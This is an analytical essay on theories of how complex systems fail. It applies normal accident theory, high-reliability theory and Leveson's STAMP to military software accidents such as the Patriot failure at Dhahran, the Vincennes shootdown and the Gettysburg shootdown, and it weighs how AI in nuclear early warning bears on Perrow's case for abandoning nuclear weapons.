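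In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's software had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. This was not a system accident in Perrow's sense, because specialists already understood the fault. A better-trained crew would not have prevented it unless someone had told them to restart the computer.

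Ding examined four other cases, using declassified documents, an archived online forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and military officials. He traced the decisions behind each outcome and asked whether they fitted his theory better than the two older ones. He also looked for signs that poor development had made a system complex or had left crews unable to manage it. Three of the cases were accidents that other writers had blamed on complex software or poor training.

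When USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although the Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The display had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. The 153-page official investigation report does not mention RCA.

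Another explanation fits Perrow's theory better. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. Ding replies that the designers should have added an alert for such changes. That criticism may rely on hindsight, and Perrow objected to blaming the operators at Three Mile Island for the same reason.

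During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements were friendly-fire incidents. Two were fatal shootdowns. In the third, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem. One of the shootdowns may also have involved an unplanned interaction, because several Patriot radars close together could produce a false missile track when they followed the same aircraft.

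In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen navigation system let several stations take control of the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment. But the crew was also exhausted and had too little training on the system, which supports high-reliability theory.

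The last case was a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its software unit, which works in short cycles and frequently consults users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several repairs within 12 hours, with advice from its users.

The cases show that decisions during development can leave crews with dangerous equipment. They are weaker evidence that the waterfall method causes accidents, because the military developed most of its software that way and Ding did not examine waterfall programs that worked safely. Perrow similarly criticised accident investigators for blaming suspicious conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions but no accident. The Kabul operation offers some contrast, but it is only one case and lasted 17 days.

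Ding mentions NORAD's 1979 false alarm only as an example of a normal accident, although the earlier warnings about NORAD's computers would also fit his own theory.

### When every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the 1986 experiment with 27 programs, made a different criticism. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which she wrote with colleagues, defines reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it produces chemicals as specified while poisoning its neighbours. A system can also be safe without being reliable, since a plant that is never built harms no one but produces nothing.

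The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how reliable parts can form an unsafe system. When the lander extended its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked correctly, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

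Like the Vandenberg launch of 1962, the crash involved no failed part, so Perrow's theory does not easily cover it. Redundancy would not have helped, because a second copy of the software would also have shut down the engines.

Leveson and colleagues therefore recommend controlling interactions by design. Engineers do not have to predict every accident to remove a hazard, separate parts that do not need to affect each other, or install an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every possible cause of sinking.

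Leveson's method, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. In simplified form, an analyst works as follows:

1. State a condition that must always hold, for example that crews can tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones.
2. Identify the people, software and organisations that are supposed to maintain it.
3. Work out what each of them believes about the state of the system, and what feedback keeps those beliefs accurate.
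4. Look for pressures, such as deadlines, that could weaken these controls over time.

Her team applied the method to NASA's plans for returning people to the Moon. In their simulation, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe but shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo more work.

The same approach suggests a limit to what nuclear commands can copy from aircraft carriers. A sailor who halts a landing almost always makes the situation safer, so does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway. Nuclear warning is like the airport, because stopping the response to a real attack is also dangerous.

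### Can Perrow's theory be tested?

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling increase risk, but they consider Perrow's definitions too vague to measure either. His chart gives each industry a single position, although plants in the same industry can differ greatly in design. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have rated some systems partly by how often they had accidents. If so, he could not use those accidents as evidence for the theory.

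They also object that Perrow's chart does not match accident rates. It puts nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, yet none has ever detonated by accident, and it puts mining much lower, although mining has always been dangerous. But total accident rates are a poor test of the chart, because Perrow's prediction is about system accidents, and he attributed most mining accidents to component failures.

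This defence makes the theory narrower. Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to very few accidents. Perrow did not count Chernobyl, the *Challenger* disaster or the chemical leak at Bhopal in India as system accidents, because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that normal accident theory probably cannot be disproved, because an accident could still happen however long a system has run safely. Whether an event counts as a normal accident also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. They still want engineers to learn the theory, because they think society ignores its warning.

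Perrow's reaction to the year 2000 computer problem illustrates the difficulty. Many people had feared that date errors would spread from one system to another, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow attributed this partly to repairs made beforehand, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. That conclusion was reasonable, but it reclassified the system and left the theory intact.

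A defender of the theory could reply that it can rank systems without measuring them precisely. For example, launch on warning is clearly more tightly coupled than waiting for a detonation, because it leaves less slack. Such a ranking can help a government choose between two designs, though it doesn't show how often either would fail.

Researchers have also tried to measure Perrow's two variables, complexity and coupling. Frederick Wolf estimated the complexity of American oil refineries from their processing units, pipes and control points. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports that the more complex and tightly coupled refineries had more chemical releases, fires and explosions. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) also found a statistically significant link between reliability and available resources, which Wolf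 associated with coupling, in a sample of 70 refineries. These results support Perrow's ranking, but a refinery with more pipes also has more places for an ordinary leak. A stronger test would count system accidents separately from ordinary failures.

Sammarco had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated computer system for controlling lights. The participants found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. The experiment did not measure accidents, but it suggests that designers can compare the complexity of two proposals before building either.

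### The Gettysburg shootdown

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets as they returned to the carrier. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

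The Navy's 152-page investigation found many problems, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe:

- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening.
- The system for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, and the operators on duty did not know. They had taken over during a shift change, according to The Washington Times (2025).
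- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead also had technical problems.
- Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they took the unknown contacts for cruise missiles.
- The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

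Perrow's theory helps explain how these problems combined. A helicopter landing reduced the information available to the crew, though it seems unrelated to identifying a jet. The threat of cruise missiles also left little time to decide. But the equipment had been unreliable for weeks, and the investigation concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The shootdown therefore looks more like a system accident if we treat the cruiser alone as the system than if we treat the whole group as the system.

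High-reliability theory is closest to the Navy's explanation of the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the duty to challenge a mistaken decision. The Berkeley researchers had seen the opposite habits on carriers in the 1980s. But poor teamwork does not explain the faulty identification system. According to TWZ, one Navy officer told reporters that the problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting weaknesses in Aegis since the shootdown.

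The Navy's public summary does not mention software. Ding had argued that military investigators tend to avoid the design process because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Applying his theory would mean examining how the Navy and its contractors developed the identification software, which the published accounts do not cover. The accounts do show that feedback broke down at sea, because information about the faults did not properly reach senior commanders.

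Leveson's method, STAMP, connects more of the evidence. The crew had a false picture of the situation, and neither their equipment nor their colleagues corrected it in time. An engineer might respond by adding an interlock that prevents the ship from firing towards the carrier's landing approach until someone has checked the identification system, but this could also delay the defence against a real cruise missile. An analyst can describe almost any accident as a failure of control, which makes STAMP as hard to disprove as Perrow's theory.

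### Software that changes often

Commercial AI suppliers release new versions frequently. Ding thinks that commercial companies' experience with short development cycles could make military software safer, although adapting their standard products to operators' needs may cost too much. Warning officers would also be a tiny share of a general AI model's users, so the supplier might change the model to suit other customers and make it worse for the officers.

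Frequent updates let engineers act on what users tell them, but they make a system less stable. Leveson and colleagues attribute the good records of air traffic control and aircraft carriers partly to technology that changed slowly. Ding also doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command and control.

A government could avoid much of this conflict by getting the feedback early. Officers could try many versions of a warning tool in exercises before the government settled the requirements, and the version in service could then change rarely. The designers of the *Vincennes* display needed early feedback from officers more than a way to send out weekly updates.

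Dhahran shows the danger of correcting faults too slowly, but telling crews to restart the computer regularly would have reduced that danger without changing the software. Contracts for AI could require suppliers to report known faults at once and suggest a temporary precaution, even if the correction had to wait for testing.

Leveson's approach also suggests putting some controls outside the model. For example, a rule could require an officer to compare an AI alert with direct sensor data before the alert could start a conference, much like the check Strategic Air Command adopted in 1980. The rule would still apply after the supplier replaced the model. Other parts of her method would be harder to use, because an analyst needs to know how each controller represents the system, and engineers could infer this for a learned component only by testing it.

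## Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear weapons, with AI added

Leveson wanted engineers to design the hazards out of dangerous systems. Perrow also favoured redesigning many technologies, but he thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

### Premises and conclusion

Perrow's argument against nuclear weapons rests on roughly these premises:

1. A system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a system accident.
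2. Better management and extra safety devices can make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.
3. An accident with nuclear weapons could kill millions of people.
4. Society could do without nuclear weapons at an acceptable cost.
5. Society should abandon a technology if its accidents could be catastrophic and the cost of doing without it is acceptable.

If all five are true, society should abandon nuclear weapons.

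Perrow applied the last premise with a second chart, which the *Book Review* describes. One axis shows how catastrophic a technology's accidents could be, and the other how much its alternatives would cost. Curved lines divide the chart into three regions.

| Recommendation | Position on the chart | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
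| Restrict | Somewhat less dangerous, or harder to replace | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Less dangerous, expensive to replace, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road traffic |

Perrow considered chemical plants complex and tightly coupled but still put them in the tolerated group, so those two properties alone were not enough for him to reject a technology. The second chart also includes component failure accidents, so the case against nuclear weapons could hold even if very few accidents meet his definition of a system accident.

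The Columbia Journal of Environmental Law's 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow also cared about who the victims would be. He distinguished between operators, other workers and passengers, bystanders, and future generations. Operators are more likely to know about a risk and to get something in return for taking it. A nuclear war would mostly harm bystanders and future generations.

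The fourth premise is the weakest. Perrow called his weighing of costs "impressionistic", and the review found his treatment of economics superficial. He could point to solar energy and safer coal-fired plants as alternatives to nuclear power, but nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and how much a country would lose by giving them up depends on how other states would then treat it. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), Perrow called unilateral nuclear disarmament "a risky venture", although he thought it could reduce accidents and help the economy. That description is hard to reconcile with the chart's low rating for the cost of alternatives.

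Perrow recommended abandoning only some dangerous systems. The closing passage of his book, which appears in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, distinguishes technologies to abandon from those to redesign or regulate. His later encyclopedia entry lists sharp reductions and complete redesign as alternatives to abandonment for systems with great potential for catastrophe. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the Fukushima nuclear disaster takes the stricter view that some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist".

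### Perrow on false warnings

Perrow was not very worried that a false warning would start a war. His book describes several false alarms a day, usually caused by weather or birds, according to *Normal Accident Theory*, a summary posted by the blogger iang (2004). Duty officers dismissed most of them quickly, and no alarm had yet led to a conference with the president. Perrow thought that with so much practice, the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well".

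The summary also suggests a safety margin of about four minutes, since preparing a response to a submarine attack took ten minutes and officers needed about six to dismiss the November 1979 alarm.

Collins writes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow was also reassured by how prone nuclear weapon systems were to failure, because he thought too few parts would work at once to produce a catastrophe by accident. A mistaken nuclear attack requires communications, crews and missiles to work, whereas a reactor can melt down because its equipment stops working. Collins points out that the weapons might also fail when a government meant to use them.

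The 1999 edition reprinted the original text with a new afterword, so these reassuring passages were still in print six years after Sagan's book. In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow accepted Sagan's more pessimistic findings about nuclear commands. He also named missile defences in space and software failures as possible new sources of system accidents.

Perrow's case against nuclear weapons did not depend on false warnings. His first chart has separate entries for military early warning and accidents with the weapons themselves. Borrie describes two such accidents. In 1961 a bomber dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single low-voltage switch stopped one from exploding. In 1980 a technician near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that pierced a missile's fuel tank. The missile later exploded, but its warhead did not. AI in a warning centre would not have affected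 either accident.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The yearly chances in this table are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

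The historical record is weak evidence about which row is right. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent in each of the next 77 years, the world would have had a 93 per cent chance of avoiding one. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would still have been 46 per cent.

Records of near-misses are also incomplete. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent". Borrie argues that even a rough estimate of the risk would be useful, because most people would refuse to board an aircraft whether its chance of crashing was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

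The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year. The research organisation RAND notes that it probably rises and falls with tension between the United States and Russia. Suppose 49 quiet years each carry a 0.01 per cent risk and one crisis year carries a 5 per cent risk. The total risk over 50 years is about 5.5 per cent, close to the figure for a steady annual risk of 0.1 per cent, but nearly all of it comes from the crisis year.

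### Which premises AI changes

AI most clearly affects the first two premises, because it could change how often accidents happen and how well people can prevent them. If the yearly chance of accidental war is 0.1 per cent without AI, the risk over 50 years is 4.9 per cent. Halving the yearly chance would lower the 50-year risk to 2.5 per cent, and doubling it would raise the 50-year risk to 9.5 per cent.

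The yearly chance of war could also stay the same because two effects cancel out. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious false alarm each year, a 10 per cent chance that officers accept it as real, and a 10 per cent chance that the president then orders an attack. The yearly chance of war is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If AI halved the number of false alarms but made officers twice as likely to accept one, the result would still be 0.1 per cent, but a government that counted only false alarms would think it had halved the risk.

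Better performance in peacetime could also hide a greater risk in a crisis. In the example with 49 quiet years, suppose AI halved the risk in each of them but raised the crisis-year risk from 5 to 6 per cent. The total would rise from about 5.5 to 6.2 per cent, even though the system was safer in every year but one. Engineers would have plenty of data from the quiet years but very little from the crisis.

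AI might also leave the risk unchanged on average while making it harder to estimate. Suppose analysts had somehow established that the yearly chance was 0.1 per cent, but after AI was introduced they thought it equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 per cent. The average risk over 50 years would hardly change, falling from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent, but the government would no longer know whether the risk was about 0.5 per cent or 9 per cent.

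The effect of this uncertainty on the argument depends on who has the burden of proof. Borrie quotes Sagan's view that people who expect nuclear weapons to be managed safely indefinitely "should have to prove their case". By that standard, AI strengthens Perrow's argument just by making the risk harder to estimate. But if critics must prove that the weapons are too dangerous, the uncertainty makes that harder to do.

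Supporters of AI could challenge the second premise by arguing that better software might eventually make the warning system safe enough. Perrow's own work gives them some support. In his encyclopedia entry, he wrote that many systems began as complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them had become less complex, less tightly coupled, or both. He thought even nuclear power plants might become highly reliable in time.

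AI in a warning centre does not make warheads more destructive, so it leaves the third premise mostly unchanged. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that AI that can track another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race. Larger arsenals could make an accidental war worse.

AI could also weaken the accidental protection that Perrow saw in unreliable equipment. Software that predicts breakdowns or reroutes messages would make an attack more likely to succeed, even one ordered by mistake.

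AI could strengthen or weaken the fourth premise. It might make disarmament less risky by helping inspectors find hidden weapons, but riskier if a state without nuclear weapons had to face rivals with much better conventional forces.

### Deterrence and the dangers of disarming

The main objection to Perrow's case is that nuclear weapons may prevent wars. Borrie cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz for the view that governments take great care with nuclear weapons because they know what the weapons can do. Supporters of deterrence also point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The US government's 2018 nuclear policy review, which Toton and Scouras quote, credits the weapons with deterring nuclear attack and helping to prevent "large-scale conventional warfare between nuclear-armed states".

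Borrie replies that a long peace can be misleading. He borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that becomes more confident with every meal until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. Before 1914, Europe had likewise gone a century without a war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars. The reply is fair, but it does not show that deterrence fails. Nobody knows how many large wars there would have been without nuclear weapons.

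A rough calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. If an accidental nuclear war would kill a billion people and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the average toll is a million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons also prevent a conventional war that would kill 50 million people and would otherwise have a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, they save an average of a million lives a year. The two effects are then equal, but a small change in any of the figures would make one larger than the other.

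The calculation leaves out deliberate nuclear war, and including it would weaken the case for keeping the weapons. Perrow would probably also have objected to comparing averages, because he judged a technology by the worst it could do and gave weight to people's dread of it. A nuclear war could end civilisation, whereas most countries recover from conventional wars.

Disarmament has risks of its own. Toton and Scouras warn that changes to nuclear arsenals can raise the risk of war as well as lower it. If two rivals had only ten missiles each, a surprise attack might destroy all of one side's missiles, so both might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. After complete disarmament, governments would still know how to build nuclear weapons and might race to rebuild them.

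These dangers are greatest if one state disarms alone or if several do so without reliable inspections. A slow, verified process would reduce them but would leave some weapons, and some risk of accidents, in place for decades. Perrow's argument supports abolition but does not include a safe way to achieve it.

The cost of nuclear weapons supports Perrow's case for abandoning them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that replacing or modernising American nuclear forces will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. The United States would save much of that sum if it gave up its weapons, though it might spend some of the savings on conventional forces.

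### Removing AI instead of the weapons

Someone could accept much of Perrow's reasoning and still conclude that governments should give up only the AI. A safety engineer with almost 40 years' experience argues a version of this view in a piece published by the Nautilus Institute. She writes that the most successful complex systems of the past were simple and built by rigorous methods, and she fears that planners will try new technologies that lead to catastrophe.

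Perrow's second chart supports this conclusion in some cases. A machine-learning component that judged whether an attack had begun could contribute to a catastrophe, and the alternative would be cheap because governments already have warning systems that work without such a component. The component would therefore belong in the chart's region for technologies to abandon. Software that predicts when a radar's cooling fan will fail has much less potential for harm and could go in the tolerated group.

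Removing AI would leave in place the risks that existed before it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from older computers, and a government that went back to such systems would still have to manage a complex and sometimes tightly coupled system. It might also lose a tool that could expose false warnings. Removing AI is a reasonable response to the risks AI adds, but it does not answer Perrow's original argument.

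### Courses short of abolition

Governments could also reduce the risk while keeping nuclear weapons. The main proposals affect Perrow's two variables differently.

| Proposal | Effect on coupling | Effect on complexity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| End launch on warning | Much looser | Little change | A real attack might destroy the silo missiles |
| Rely on submarines | Looser for the state that owns them | Lower if the state retires other forces | Orders still have to reach the submarines |
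| Limit AI to some functions | Stops AI from tightening it | Stops AI from adding to it | AI can still influence warning officers through intelligence reports |
| Assess risks before adoption | No direct effect | No direct effect | Tests cannot measure very rare failures |
| Agree limits with other states | Looser if both sides lower their readiness | Lower if fewer alerts provoke counter-alerts | Software is hard to inspect |

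A government could end launch on warning by changing its plans. Supporters of de-alerting want to go further and physically lengthen the time needed to launch, for example by removing warheads from land-based missiles. Borrie reports that some governments and experts have long called for such measures. *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk* reports that American and Russian military leaders were reluctant to change their operations and did not implement the proposals. Critics considered some of the proposals cumbersome or unnecessary.

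De-alerting could also create a danger in a crisis. A government that began putting warheads back on its missiles might appear to be preparing an attack, and its rival might do the same. A government could avoid this problem by changing its plans instead, but other countries could not see the change and might not believe it.

De-alerting could also conflict with relying on submarines. Some proposals would set verified limits on where submarines can patrol, which could make them easier to find and so give leaders less reason to wait before launching.

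The Federation of American Scientists supports judging each use of AI separately. It notes that even a relatively safe use, such as modelling how warheads age, could leak weapons secrets if the model were insecure. Limiting AI to the safer uses would prevent some new interactions and have few drawbacks, but it would not simplify the existing chain.

The federation proposes that several parts of the US government, including Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads, write a standard risk assessment to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then carry it out by measuring how often a model confidently makes things up under realistic conditions, testing it with tired or distracted operators, and staging attacks on the software. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons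 Council, which oversees decisions about the US arsenal.

These tests could expose a poor tool before anyone relied on it, but they could not show whether the yearly chance of war was 0.01 or 0.1 per cent. Perrow also distrusted formal risk assessment because he thought it often supported what powerful people already wanted. His suspicion applies here, since Strategic Command would help assess tools it hopes to use. Outside fail-safe reviewers could check its judgement.

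Agreements would have to cover more than the understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could include notice of missile tests, lower readiness of nuclear forces and limits on AI in warning systems. No state can fully protect itself by changing only its own system. RAND describes how a false warning could lead either American or Russian forces to launch. It also considers launches by Russia alone, including one that follows a false reading by the Perimeter system. If the United States ended launch on warning, it would have more time to recognise its own false alarms, but Russian officers might have no more time to recognise theirs.
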